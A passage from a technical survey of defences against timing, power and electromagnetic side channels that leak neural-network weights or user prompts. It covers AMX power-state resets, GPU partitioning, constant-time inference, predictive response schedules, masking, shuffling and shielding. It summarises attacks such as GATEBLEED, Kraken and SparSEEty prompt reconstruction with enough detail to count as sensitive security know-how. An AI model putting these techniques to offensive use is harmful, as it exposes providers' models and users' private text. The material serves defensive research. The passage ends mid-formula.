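The reset fails against the magnifier because the attacker's code and the event it measures can run in the same program, with no switch between them to trigger a reset. The remote attack can also happen entirely within the server's own turns on the processor. The results for the first two cold stages are harder to explain, because if AMX stayed in one stage, its delay would be constant and every form of the attack should fail. Those settings probably still allow some movement between stages.

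"None" in the last column refers only to the wake-up delay. Whatever state AMX is held in, a remote client can still notice that an early exit takes less total time. Holding AMX cold might increase the time difference, because each skipped layer would have taken longer to run.

### Where the two accounts differ

The 2025 paper credits Lenovo's June 2024 firmware with stopping the most serious variants, which use power gates 3, 4 and 5. The 2026 account repeats this, but elsewhere says the firmware removes only the two deepest stages and leaves the membership attack working. It also describes the firmware as a form of the reset at each switch, which should have stopped that attack. A provider would therefore need to test its own servers before relying on the update.

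The accounts also differ on whether software alone can perform the reset. In 2025, Kalyanapu and colleagues suggested that the operating system could use TILERELEASE, an existing instruction that releases AMX's registers. In 2026, Kalyanapu and colleagues wrote that software alone can't reach the circuit that controls AMX's power, so the defence needs hardware support. If so, an operating system on current chips can't provide this protection by itself.

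Their figures for power differ too. In the 2025 paper, deeper stages saved power but were slower, as one would expect. A chart in the 2026 account instead shows extra power and extra time both rising with depth, one to 16% and the other to 33%, although its text still gives 12% extra power for keeping AMX warm and 35% extra time for keeping it cold. The text also gives a range of 2% to 12% for the warm setting, but the 2025 paper gave that range for the reset.

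Some of the running-time figures are hard to reconcile with the wake-up delays. The longest wake-up takes 10 microseconds, so one per switch at 1,000 switches a second would add 10 milliseconds per second, or 1%, but the 2025 paper reports 30%. The paper also states that every operation incurs the full delay when AMX is held cold. If each instruction took 20,000 cycles instead of 50, a model that used AMX heavily would run hundreds of times slower, not 35% slower as reported. The test program may have used AMX rarely, or it may have incurred one delay per burst of instructions. In the second case, AMX might still be warm just after a burst, when the attacker measures it.

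### Whether a cold AMX still reveals zeros

Keeping AMX in its lowest power state could preserve a different leak. THOR's method of finding zero weights worked clearly only when AMX had recently been idle, and the 2025 GATEBLEED paper reports that this effect occurs in the lowest power state.

The cold setting would therefore probably stop an attacker from learning when the model last used AMX, but not from learning how many zeros it multiplied. It might make the zeros easier to detect, because every multiplication would start in the state where zeros affect timing. These are inferences from the two attacks, not measured results. GATEBLEED's five delays didn't depend on the numbers being multiplied, but there could still be smaller differences within one stage.

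THOR recommends keeping AMX warm, which avoids the problem. The choice between warm and cold therefore affects security as well as electricity use and speed, but a team that tested only for GATEBLEED would rate both settings as secure.

### Dividing a GPU

The temporal-fence experiments used processor cores running ordinary programs, not GPUs running neural networks. Clearing a GPU's cache might cause an acceptably small delay, since refilling a 50-megabyte cache at 3.2 terabytes per second takes about 16 microseconds, or 0.8% of a two-millisecond turn. Resetting all the other state would be harder because it would require the manufacturer's help and a way to save the work of thousands of unfinished threads.

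Partitioning avoids frequent resets. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances, each with its own arithmetic units and its own share of the cache and memory. Customers' workloads in different instances run at the same time, without the shared schedule that Kim and colleagues exploited.

But a partition protects only the components that its designers divided, much as the first fence.t protected only what it cleared. Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that MIG instances still shared the GPU's last-level TLB, and they used it to send data from one instance to another. Separate caches and memory therefore weren't enough to isolate the instances completely. This was a covert channel with a cooperating sender, so it doesn't show that a neighbour could recover weights.

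Power use could also leak information between instances, because they share one chip and one power limit. If one customer's multiplications draw enough power to make the GPU lower a shared clock, another customer could notice their own fixed calculation slowing down. The power and clock speed measurements described earlier came from undivided GPUs, so this leak between instances is plausible but unproven.

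Partitions also waste capacity when a job doesn't fit their sizes. A model that needs 30% of a GPU doesn't fit in two sevenths (28.6%), so it has to take three sevenths (42.9%) and leaves 30% of that share idle. Other customers can't use the idle part without restoring the sharing that the partition was meant to prevent.

### Hardware for one customer

Exclusive use of a machine is the simplest blanket defence against co-resident attackers. Other customers can't time the caches, predictors or power states that depend on the model if they can't run code on the machine. The defender has to keep outsiders' code off the machine, but doesn't need to identify every channel.

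Giving each customer separate cores is cheaper than giving each a separate machine, but the cores still share a large cache, a connection to memory and a power budget. Separate machines don't share these, but they may still share storage and network links.

The cost of giving each customer exclusive hardware depends on how steady demand is. Suppose ten customers each need ten GPUs at their busiest but only four on average. Exclusive hardware would take 100 GPUs, of which 60 would be idle on average. If the busy periods rarely coincide, a shared pool of 50 might be enough, so exclusive use would double the hardware bill. A company whose model already fills whole machines around the clock would pay almost nothing extra.

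A machine still needs a reset when it passes from one customer to another, but if that happens infrequently, even a slow reset takes up little of the machine's time. If customers rented machines by the hour, a one-minute restart between them would take 1.7% of the time, less than the 2.1% that microreset took at 1,000 switches a second. Turning the machine off also clears most state without anyone having to identify it, though not what the storage drives or firmware keep.

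Exclusive hardware does not protect against remote clients, someone with an antenna, or the machine's own operator. An ordinary product decision can also remove its protection against co-resident attackers. If an AI service lets requests run users' own code on the machine that holds the model, those users become co-resident attackers, even though the hardware is reserved for a single company.

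## Constant-time execution and fixed response schedules

Remote clients can time a machine's replies even when the machine is reserved for one customer. Defenders can keep those times from revealing secrets in two ways. Constant-time execution makes the computation's running time independent of secrets. A fixed response schedule lets the running time vary, but releases each reply at a moment that doesn't depend on it.

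Suppose a model has six layers that take 10 milliseconds each, and exits after two layers if its confidence is high enough. A constant-time version runs all six layers for every input. A fixed schedule lets the model stop after two layers, then holds the reply for another 40 milliseconds. A remote client waits 60 milliseconds either way, but a program on the same core can detect that the model with the fixed schedule stopped early. Idle-instruction padding failed against GATEBLEED because it equalised the response time without making the computation constant-time.

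### What a constant-time model gives up

Enforcing constant-time execution would slow a dense model little, because it is already close to constant-time. Many recent speed-ups, however, skip calculations, and which ones they skip depends on the input and the weights.

| Shortcut | What it can reveal | Constant-time replacement | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping multiplications by zero | Which weights or intermediate values are zero | Do every multiplication | 47% in the example below |
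| Exiting early | The model's confidence | Run every layer | Three times the layers, if the exit comes after two of six |
| Choosing experts | Which experts the model chose | Run every expert | Up to 8 times the expert computation, for 2 experts of 16 |
| Reusing stored results for a repeated prompt | Whether someone sent the prompt before | Process the prompt again | The full cost of reading the prompt |

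In networks that use ReLU, many neurons output zero, so a server can skip the weights that would multiply those zeros. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a 32% reduction in computation from skipping them in OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Going back to dense execution therefore takes 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, times as much work as the sparse version, which is a 47% increase.

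Jo and colleagues showed that a model can leak a user's text when the weights it reads depend on the prompt. They ran a model inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX and used the host's control of memory to see which weights it read. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to reconstruct prompts and answers almost word for word, and it slowed inference by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker already had the base model's weights and needed to recover only the user's text. Dense execution would have read the same weights for every prompt.

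A constant-time model with early exits would run all its layers and then use a mask to select the early answer. This saves no computation, and the full answer is already available, so in practice constant-time execution means removing early exits.

The requirement also applies to the software around the model. Kalyanapu and colleagues found leaky code in ggml, a machine-learning library that uses AMX only if the batch size isn't 1. A program that multiplied every matrix in full could still reveal whether it was serving one request or several.

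### Running every expert

In a mixture of experts with 16 experts, a layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₁₆E₁₆(x)

where E₁(x) is the first expert's result for input x, and g₁ is the share that the model gives to that result. If the model chooses two experts, the other 14 shares are zero and the server normally skips those experts. A constant-time server calculates all 16 results and multiplies 14 of them by zero, which takes 16 / 2 = 8 times as much expert computation. Kalyanapu and colleagues give this example and call the cost impractical for high-throughput systems.

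The rest of the model takes no longer than before. If experts normally account for 60% of the running time, an eightfold increase in expert time raises the total to 0.4 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 times the original. A layer that uses four of 128 experts, like the one described earlier, would need 32 times as much expert computation.

Batching can reduce the slowdown from running every expert when reading weights from memory is the bottleneck. If 32 tokens are each routed to two of 16 experts, evenly and independently, they will need an average of 15.8 experts. The server already has to read nearly all the weights, so running every expert mostly adds arithmetic, and the slowdown is less than eightfold if the arithmetic units were partly idle. With a single request, running every expert requires the server to read eight times as many expert weights.

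A compromise that takes less computation than running every expert is to give each expert a fixed number of places in every batch and fill the empty ones with dummy data. The batch of 32 normally needs 64 expert computations, and running every expert on every piece of text takes 512. Eight places per expert would take 128, twice the normal amount. But if more than eight pieces of text are assigned to the same expert, the server has to drop, delay or redirect the excess, and that decision depends on the input. If assignments were even and independent, this would happen in about one batch in five. The server would also have to hide how it moves data into the places.

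*CipherGenome* (2026) uses padding in each layer of a 15.1-billion-parameter genome model whose experts process encrypted data on outside servers. It reports that this padding and other measures together reduced routing leakage to near chance in tests, but this result is not a bound on the leakage.

Another approach is to select the expert secretly and run only that one. *SecMoE* (2026) does this with cryptography, because evaluating every expert would cancel the benefit of a sparse model. On an ordinary processor, the server would have to read the weights of all 16 experts and mask out 15 sets to keep the selection secret. For a single piece of text, masking a weight takes about as much work as multiplying by it, so the server would save little.

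Kalyanapu and colleagues warn that running every expert might still reveal the choice of expert, because AMX would take longer to wake for the first multiplication the model needed. This could happen if the unwanted experts ran as idle instructions. If all 16 experts do real multiplications in the same order, AMX should wake at the same point every time. The paper reports no experiment that contradicts this.

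Some proposals only partly hide which experts were chosen. *MoEcho* (2025) suggests running the chosen experts in random order, while *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) suggests adding noise to the routing or periodically renaming the experts. These methods take less computation than running every expert, but none provides a bound on leakage.

### Measured costs

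Activation functions are harder to make constant-time than matrix multiplication. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, rewrote several of them for a small Arm processor. Their versions use a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and one division, with masks in place of branches for very large or small inputs.

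| Function | Unprotected cycles | Constant-time cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 12 | 88 |
| Sigmoid | About 221 | 88 |
| Tanh | About 403 | 88 |

The constant-time sigmoid and tanh were faster than the original library functions, which were slow. The largest error in the new tanh was below 0.0001. ReLU became seven times slower because the team added dummy arithmetic to make it take as long as the others. This hides which function is used as well as its input. Activation functions are a small part of the computation in most networks, so even this slowdown might hardly affect the total running time. For example, a neuron with 4,096 inputs does 4,096 multiplications for each activation.

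Protecting table lookups adds more overhead. A language-model server first runs a tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in tables. The addresses of these lookups reveal the prompt. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides them by making extra reads and periodically shuffling the data. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a common form of ORAM made the tokenizer about 19.3 times slower and the average wait for the first token of an answer 3.1 times as long.

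Because the tables never change, their own design can keep several differently shuffled copies and reshuffle used ones in the background while others handle lookups. It also tokenizes later parts of the prompt while the GPU works on earlier parts. For prompts of the length common in commercial services, three of the four models tested produced their first token as quickly as without protection. The prompt's length remains visible, and the method protects prompts rather than weights.

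*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain in training networks with very wide layers, where its specialised design was 13 to 470 times faster than one based on a general-purpose ORAM. The paper defines a computation as oblivious if an observer with limited computing power can't distinguish the memory accesses for any two inputs of the same length. This definition doesn't guarantee equal running times, and the paper explicitly excludes timing attacks.

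### When identical instructions take different times

Constant-time execution removes leaks through any component whose behaviour depends only on instructions and addresses, including components that nobody has listed. For example, an undiscovered cache in the processor would go through the same states for every secret if it responded only to addresses.

The argument fails for components whose timing depends on the values they process, such as AMX, which multiplies by zero faster. Developers therefore need manufacturers to guarantee that an instruction's timing does not depend on its operands. Arm and Intel guarantee this for certain instructions in particular modes, but constant-time inference would need the guarantee for every matrix instruction it uses.

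The compiler can also remove a programmer's constant-time protections. Tyvodar and colleagues wrote ReLU as an ordinary choice between x and zero, and the compiler produced instructions with constant timing. When they wrote the other functions in the same style, the timing varied, so they switched to explicit masks and inspected the compiled code. They warn that whole-program optimisation could reintroduce branches. Their final versions took the same number of cycles for every input they tried, on one type of chip with interrupts turned off. A provider using other hardware or another compiler would have to repeat the checks.

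### Waiting for the slowest answer

The simplest response schedule holds every reply until the slowest possible computation would have finished. All replies then take the same time, so k = 1 in the log₂(k) bound and the response time reveals zero bits.

The delay added by constant-time execution depends on how much the running time varies. It was modest for the hospital system in *FEATUREBLEED*, but it would be very long for a service that generates text. At 100 tokens per second, a 20-token answer takes 0.2 seconds and a 4,000-token answer takes 40 seconds, so everyone would have to wait 40 seconds, even for a short answer. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) notes that constant-time programs must either cut off long inputs or reveal an upper limit on their size. A text service would also need a public limit on the length of its answers.

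Rounding each response time up to the next of several fixed slots reduces the wait compared with delaying every reply to the maximum. If the server releases each reply 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds after the request, a short answer takes 5 seconds instead of 40. The client can distinguish four response times, so the timing of each reply reveals at most two bits, and the timing of a million replies reveals at most 2 million bits. An error message or a missing reply would add a fifth outcome unless the server also responded on schedule in those cases.

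### Predictive mitigation

The bound is much smaller if the server can't move freely between slots. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, wrapped a system in a mitigator that delays its outputs to limit the information in their timing. They showed that such mitigators can meet any chosen bound at some cost in performance. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at the predicted time. A simple version for a server that handles one request after another works like this:

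1. Start with a prediction of 5 seconds.
2. When a request arrives, start computing the answer.
3. If the answer is ready within the predicted time, hold it until exactly that time has passed since the request.
4. If the answer isn't ready by then, send nothing and double the prediction. Release the answer when the new prediction expires, or double again if it still isn't ready.
5. Keep the longer prediction for all later requests.

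Each failure to meet the deadline is a misprediction, and the period between two mispredictions is an epoch. Within an epoch, the client can work out every release time in advance, so the only new information is when the epoch ends.

If no answer takes more than 40 seconds, the prediction can double at most three times. Each doubling happens at one of the million replies or never, which gives at most 1,000,001 possibilities. In general, for M replies and at most N doublings,

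leakage ≤ N × log₂(M + 1)

Here the limit is 3 × log₂(1,000,001), or about 60 bits. The release times are the same four as before (5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds), but the total limit falls from 2 million bits to 60 because the prediction can only increase. Ten times as many replies would raise the limit to only about 70 bits. Without a cap on running time, the number of doublings would grow only with the logarithm of the running time, so total leakage would grow roughly as the square of a logarithm.

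After a single 40-second answer, everyone waits 40 seconds for every later reply. The server can reset the prediction to 5 seconds at points fixed in advance, such as after every 10,000 replies, but each reset allows three more doublings.

| Schedule | Most that a million replies can reveal |
|---|---|
| Always 40 seconds | 0 bits |
| Predictive, never reset | 60 bits |
| Predictive, reset every 10,000 replies | About 4,000 bits |
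| Free choice of four slots | 2,000,000 bits |

Real services have more varied requests than this example. The web system of Zhang and colleagues, which limits leakage to 850 bits over 100,000 requests, is a better guide to them. Four free slots would have allowed 200,000 bits over as many requests.

Sixty bits is less than four 16-bit weights, but it could reveal whether each of 60 records was in the training set. The limit assumes that all customers share one prediction. If 1,000 customers each had a separate prediction and received 1,000 replies, each could learn about 30 bits, and together they could learn 30,000. Sharing one prediction avoids this but lets one customer with a slow request delay everyone else.

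### What the schedule covers

The 60-bit limit doesn't depend on why an answer was late. A cache miss, a cold matrix unit, a lower clock speed or an undiscovered power state can affect the client's observations only by making the server miss a deadline, and the calculation counts every possible pattern of missed deadlines. The limit therefore covers unlisted causes, including new ones on future hardware.

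A fixed response schedule requires replies to be sent exactly on time. If the same processor runs the model and sends the replies, a heavy computation might delay sending by a few microseconds, and a client who averaged many replies might notice. A separate device that receives finished answers and sends them on schedule would make this less likely. Any remaining delays need to be measured. Cock, Ge and colleagues tested delivering server responses at fixed times as one of several timing defences for seL4, and collected 2,000 hours of observations across the channels they studied.

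Like any limit on response times, the bound holds only against an attacker who sees only the replies and their timing. An attacker who shares the hardware or picks up its emissions with an antenna may be able to detect the waiting period clearly, because the chip is less active then.

*Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) combines predictive mitigation with rules for writing programs. A program that passes the paper's checks provably leaks only a bounded amount through its external timing. The proof accounts for hardware such as instruction caches and states its assumptions about that hardware, so a hardware designer can check whether a processor satisfies them. This approach is more demanding than wrapping an existing server in a mitigator, which can ignore the server's internal workings.

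### Streamed answers

Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, so an observer sees 500 arrival times for an answer of 500 tokens. If each token can independently arrive in any of four time slots, one answer could reveal 1,000 bits, and a million such answers could reveal a billion.

A server can instead release tokens at a steady rate. Suppose the model usually produces a token every 10 milliseconds but sometimes pauses for 100. If the server releases one token every 20 milliseconds and starts with at least five in reserve, the pause doesn't change the release times. The user gets 50 tokens per second instead of 100. The first release also has to follow a schedule, because prompt processing time varies too.

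If the reserve runs out, the server can treat this as a misprediction and double the interval. With at most three doublings, the leakage limit for 500 million tokens is 3 × log₂(500,000,001), or about 87 bits. This is only 27 bits more than the limit for a million complete replies, but a single long pause would slow every later token.

Sending tokens at a steady rate still reveals how many the server sent. The client can count them anyway, but an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection would not otherwise know the number. If answers can have any length from 1 to 4,000 tokens, the length can reveal up to 12 bits. Padding each answer with dummy tokens to the next multiple of 500 would leave eight possible lengths, which reveal at most three bits.

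### Why random delays average out

Adding a random delay makes a single timing measurement less informative, but an attacker can average many measurements. If the delays are independent, averaging n measurements reduces their random variation by a factor of √n, so doubling the spread of the delays only forces the attacker to collect four times as many measurements.

Tyvodar and colleagues tested this on their activation functions before writing the constant-time versions. With random delays added, ReLU took 10.0 microseconds on average, sigmoid 12.4 and tanh 14.5, each with a standard deviation of about 4.5. They recorded 10,000 timings per function to learn these patterns, then timed an unknown function repeatedly and calculated which pattern fitted best. The correct one stood out after about 2,000 measurements. On their figures, 100 would usually be enough, because the average would then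 vary by only about 0.45 microseconds and neighbouring functions differ by more than 2.

Random delay can be inefficient even against a single measurement. Suppose a server's true response time is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 milliseconds.

| Rule | Average added delay | Maximal leakage from one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Send immediately | 0 ms | 2 bits |
| Round up to 20 or 40 ms | 5 ms | 1 bit |
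| Add 0, 10 or 20 ms at random | 10 ms | 1 bit |
| Toss a coin between rounding up to 20 or 40 ms and always waiting for 40 ms | 10 ms | 0.58 bit |
| Always wait for 40 ms | 15 ms | 0 bits |

The random delay adds twice as much overhead as rounding for the same leakage. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* proves that, against observers who only watch, the lowest-overhead way to meet a leakage limit for most timing channels is a fixed rule for delaying replies, or a random choice between two fixed rules.

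The difference grows if the attacker can send the same request many times and its true running time doesn't change. The attacker can then average out the random delays and learn the full two bits. With rounding, every repeat gets the same response time, so the attacker never learns more than one bit.

Random delays can support a weaker guarantee if the defender knows how much one person's data can change the running time. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* points out that differential privacy requires only that changing one record makes little difference to the distribution of running times, so times can still vary between inputs. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, study programs whose output and running time together meet this standard, since the two might reveal more in combination than separately.

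This guarantee also weakens with repetition. Under the simplest rule, which adds the ε values, 100 replies with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is also hard to apply to unlisted channels, because the defender has to know the largest change that one record could cause. A predictive schedule doesn't need this figure, since an unexpectedly slow answer only counts as one of the mispredictions the bound already allows for.

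### Coarser timers

A defender can give programs a less precise clock instead of changing the timing of operations. Browsers already do this, and Chrome's timer has a resolution of 5 microseconds. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that suppressing GATEBLEED would require a resolution of 10 microseconds, about 20,000 times coarser than the processor's own half-nanosecond counter. They consider this unacceptable for ordinary software.

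Their 10-microsecond clock interval matches AMX's longest wake-up delay, but it doesn't hide all shorter timing differences. Suppose an operation takes 1 microsecond for one secret and 2 for another. If it starts at a random point between ticks, the clock advances during the operation in 10% of runs for the first secret and 20% for the second. A few hundred repetitions would usually distinguish the two secrets.

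An attacker can also enlarge the timing difference before measuring it. GATEBLEED's magnifier produces a delay of about 5.5 microseconds, just large enough for Chrome's timer to register. A program with two threads may not need the system's clock, because one thread can count continuously while the other runs the operation being timed. Remote clients use their own clocks, so a coarser timer on the server doesn't affect them.

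## Masking, shielding and limits on measurement

Coarser clocks, fences, resets and fixed schedules do nothing against an attacker with a probe or antenna, because the chip still has to use energy to multiply the weights. The defender can try to make each recording less informative, weaken the signal, or limit how many recordings an attacker can collect.

### Splitting a weight into random shares

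Masking makes individual signals uninformative by splitting each secret into random parts called shares. The device computes on each share separately and combines the results only at the end.

Suppose a device uses whole numbers from 0 to 15 and wraps around after 15, so 16 becomes 0. To multiply a secret weight of 5 by an input of 3, the device splits the weight into two shares, picking one at random and choosing the other so that the two add up to 5.

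| Run | Shares of the weight | Shares times 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 and 10 | 1 and 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 and 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 and 13 | 8 and 7 | 15 |

The answer is always 15, but the number 5 never appears. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, whatever the weight is. The attacker therefore can't predict what the register will hold, so correlation analysis on a single moment in the trace fails.

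In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) describe the usual security claim, t-probing security. It means that an attacker who sees any t of the values calculated during a run learns nothing about the secrets, so the defender doesn't need to know which values leak. T-probing security requires splitting each secret into at least t + 1 shares. Two steps that are secure separately can be insecure when one feeds into the other, so the team proved a stricter property that lets developers chain the steps of a network safely. Their proofs are for two shares (t = 1).

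### Why masking needs noise

A trace records both shares at different moments, and an attacker can combine them. In the earlier example, a secret bit is stored as two random bits, which match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. Suppose each stored 1 adds one unit to the signal.

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Sum of the two signals | Average sum | Average squared sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
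| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two secrets give the same average sum but different average squared sums. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues borrowed this squaring step from attacks on masking when they combined several uses of one weight.

Noise makes the combination much harder to read. In this one-bit case, if each share's signal has a correlation of ρ with the share, the combined signal has a correlation of ρ² with the secret. With d shares it is ρ to the power of d, so the earlier rule of thumb becomes

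n ≈ 25 / ρ^(2d)

| Correlation per share | One share (no masking) | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 traces | 38 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 2.5 billion | 25 trillion |

Extra shares are very effective if the signal is already noisy, but add almost no protection otherwise. In *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026), an attack succeeded with a single trace against a cryptographic routine with tenth-order masking, even though the routine's security proof was valid. The proof assumes the attacker sees only a limited number of values, but a real trace gives a noisy view of all of them. The paper finds that the extra noise needed to make such a proof meaningful can be substantial and hard to achieve.

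Neural networks are harder to protect with masking because they use each weight many times. Suppose a chip loads the same share 1,000 times in one run, with a correlation of 0.01 each time and independent noise. Averaging the measurements of those loads raises the correlation to about 0.3, which reduces the number of traces needed when the weight is split into two shares from 2.5 billion to about 3,000. The device could choose new shares more often within a run, but it would need more random numbers.

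The shares must also leak independently. Many designs combine shares with exclusive or instead of addition, so they might split 5 (0101) into 3 (0011) and 6 (0110). If the chip writes the second share into the register that held the first, two bits flip, which is the number of ones in 5. The same is true of every random split, so the register leaks the number of ones in the secret even though the program never calculates the secret. Signals that reach a circuit at slightly different times can cause glitches that mix shares in a similar way. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) therefore proved their design secure in a model that allows for these glitches, and tested it with up to a million traces.

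### Activation functions and floating-point numbers

Multiplying by a known input and adding are easy to mask because the device can process each share separately. Activation functions can't be computed this way. Suppose a device uses 4-bit arithmetic, where 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, and splits a neuron's total of 3 into shares of 10 and 9, whose sum of 19 wraps around to 3. The shares stand for −6 and −7, so applying ReLU to each gives 0 and 0, but the right answer is 3. The device has to find the sign of the total without recombining the shares, which takes a long series of masked operations on individual bits. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies the activation function and the final choice of the highest score as the main sources of overhead, because both depend on the sign. Its method uses lookup tables and performs 42% better than earlier software masking.

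Floating-point numbers are hard to mask because they round. To hide a weight of 0.0123, a device might add a random share, such as 1,000,000. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so the sum rounds to 1,000,000 and the weight is lost. A small random share would preserve the weight, but the sum would then reveal its approximate size. Athanasiou and colleagues avoided this by using fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point. They also had to mask the rounding step after each multiplication.

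### What masked networks cost

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) introduced the first masked neural network hardware, an FPGA design that recognised handwritten digits. It split each input, rather than each weight, into two random shares, so the attacker no longer knew what the chip was multiplying. Every weight was −1 or +1. In an ordinary network, a weight of zero would still give zero for both shares, which could reveal it. Masking made inference take 2.8 times as long and the circuit 2.3 times as large. The baseline for judging the protection is less clear, because the abstract says that 200 traces break the unprotected version, while the worked example needs about 40,000.

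Splitting ordinary integers can also leak through the sign. If a chip subtracts a random number between 0 and 255 from a pixel without wrapping around, the result is negative 21% of the time for a pixel of 200 and 80% of the time for a pixel of 50. *BoMaNet* (2020) points out this weakness in earlier work and masks the whole network with exclusive-or operations. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this approach takes only 3.5% more time but needs 5.9 times the circuit area.

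Athanasiou and colleagues masked neural networks in software without restricting them to two-valued weights. Masking slowed fully connected networks by a factor of about five and image networks by a factor of two to three. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later claimed that masking works only for networks with two-valued weights, which this result contradicts. The paper is right, though, that masking doesn't hide the architecture, because a masked layer still has a characteristic length and pattern of memory traffic.

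None of these designs implements a language model or runs on a GPU. Each share has to be as wide as the running total, so a layer that adds up 8-bit products in a 32-bit total needs two 32-bit shares for each 8-bit weight. The device then has to read eight times as much memory for the weights, and reading weights often limits the speed of a language model. It also needs new random numbers for every run. Athanasiou and colleagues reduced how many it needs from a number proportional to the number of weights to one proportional to the number of layers.

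### Shuffling and added noise

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If a neuron has 64 products to add, the product the attacker wants is computed at a given moment in only 1 run out of 64. The correlation falls by a factor of 64, so the attacker needs 64², or 4,096, times as many traces.

If an attacker adds up the measurements from all 64 moments, the sum always includes the right product, but with 64 times the noise variance. The correlation therefore falls by a factor of only 8, and the attacker needs 64 times as many traces. An attack that took 2,500 traces without shuffling would take about 10 million using a single moment, but only 160,000 using the sum.

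The device also has to hide the order it chose. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a leak-resistant version of Fisher-Yates, the usual algorithm for generating a random order. Shuffling can still be useful on top of masking, because the attacker then has to find both shares. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) found that shuffling impeded a straightforward attack that combined two shares. Shuffling has less effect on a GPU, because *Kraken* already adds the predictions for 16 products that a group of threads calculates together, and changing the order within that group wouldn't change the sum.

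Adding noise is simple but inefficient. To make an attack take 100 times as many traces, the defender has to increase the total variance of the signal 100-fold. If most of the existing variance comes from the chip's own circuits, the defender would have to add about 99 times as much random switching as the chip already does.

### Training several versions of each layer

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator. Buyers can't change its hardware, and it can't run the operations that masking needs. The researchers instead trained several versions of each layer's weights and picked one for each layer at random at every inference. They also picked versions at random for each training batch, so that any combination would work together. An extra term in the training objective rewarded differences between the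 versions.

The chip can't branch while running, so it multiplies the required version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. Its compiler doesn't allow this for convolutional layers, which slide a filter across an image, so for those the chip runs every version in random order and keeps one result.

| Network and protected layers | Versions | Inference time | Model size | Training time | Accuracy, percentage points |
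|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, both layers | 2 | 3.43× | 2.29× | 1.85× | +0.6 |
| Digits, both layers | 8 | 5.14× | 4.33× | 30.1× | −0.5 |
| Small photographs, all layers | 2 | 2.58× | 2.06× | 2.39× | −0.5 |
| EfficientNet, first two layers | 3 | 3.17× | 1.04× | 2.7× | −0.3 |

Kurian and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. With two versions and 100,000 traces, the peak t-value in the digit network's second layer fell from 312 to 101. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, an evaluator would need about 9.5 times as many traces to reach 312 again. The first layer's peak barely changed, from 155 to 152, which they attribute to leakage from the input itself.

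With eight versions pushed much further apart, t-values for most of the second layer fell below the usual threshold of 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above it. But this test used only 20,000 traces, and a t-value of 4.5 at that size corresponds to about 10 at 100,000. A large part of that layer might therefore fail the larger test. The paper also gives a formula for predicting a design's t-values before it is built, but the predictions were off by an average of 12, too much to tell whether a design will pass at 4.5.

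This is a retrained model, so it doesn't count as a non-learned defence, and it doesn't bound leakage. If eight versions were completely unrelated, an attacker targeting one of them would predict the signal correctly in an eighth of the runs and need 64 times as many traces. The attacker would also need to recover only one version of each layer, because the training makes every combination work.

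### Shielding and distance

Horvath and colleagues suggest masking or shuffling to defend against a probe held close to the chip, where shielding is difficult because the attacker can remove it. They argue that metal shielding alone would solve the problem for an antenna further away. They report no tests of these measures.

Simple physics shows roughly how much shielding might help. Far from a source, the strength of a radio signal is inversely proportional to distance. If noise dominates the recording, the correlation falls by the same factor as the signal, and the number of traces needed rises by the square of that factor. Ten times the distance therefore means 100 times as many traces. A shield rated at 60 decibels reduces signal strength a thousandfold, which multiplies the number of traces by a million. *Kraken*'s attack from a metre away would then need 2 trillion traces instead of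 2 million. Collecting them would take about 1,800 years at the rate the same group achieved in *BarraCUDA*, which was 3 million traces a day from a small board.

A better antenna would recover some of this, and a real enclosure has openings for air and cables. The defender also has to test the right frequencies. In one *Kraken* experiment, monitoring software reported a clock of 2,865 MHz, but the signal at that frequency was negligible and the weights leaked at 2,565 MHz. Signals from the card's memory were stronger than those at either frequency.

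Shielding can, in principle, support a true bound. If a signal of power S reaches the attacker along with random noise of power N, over a range of frequencies B wide, then no encoding can carry more than

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

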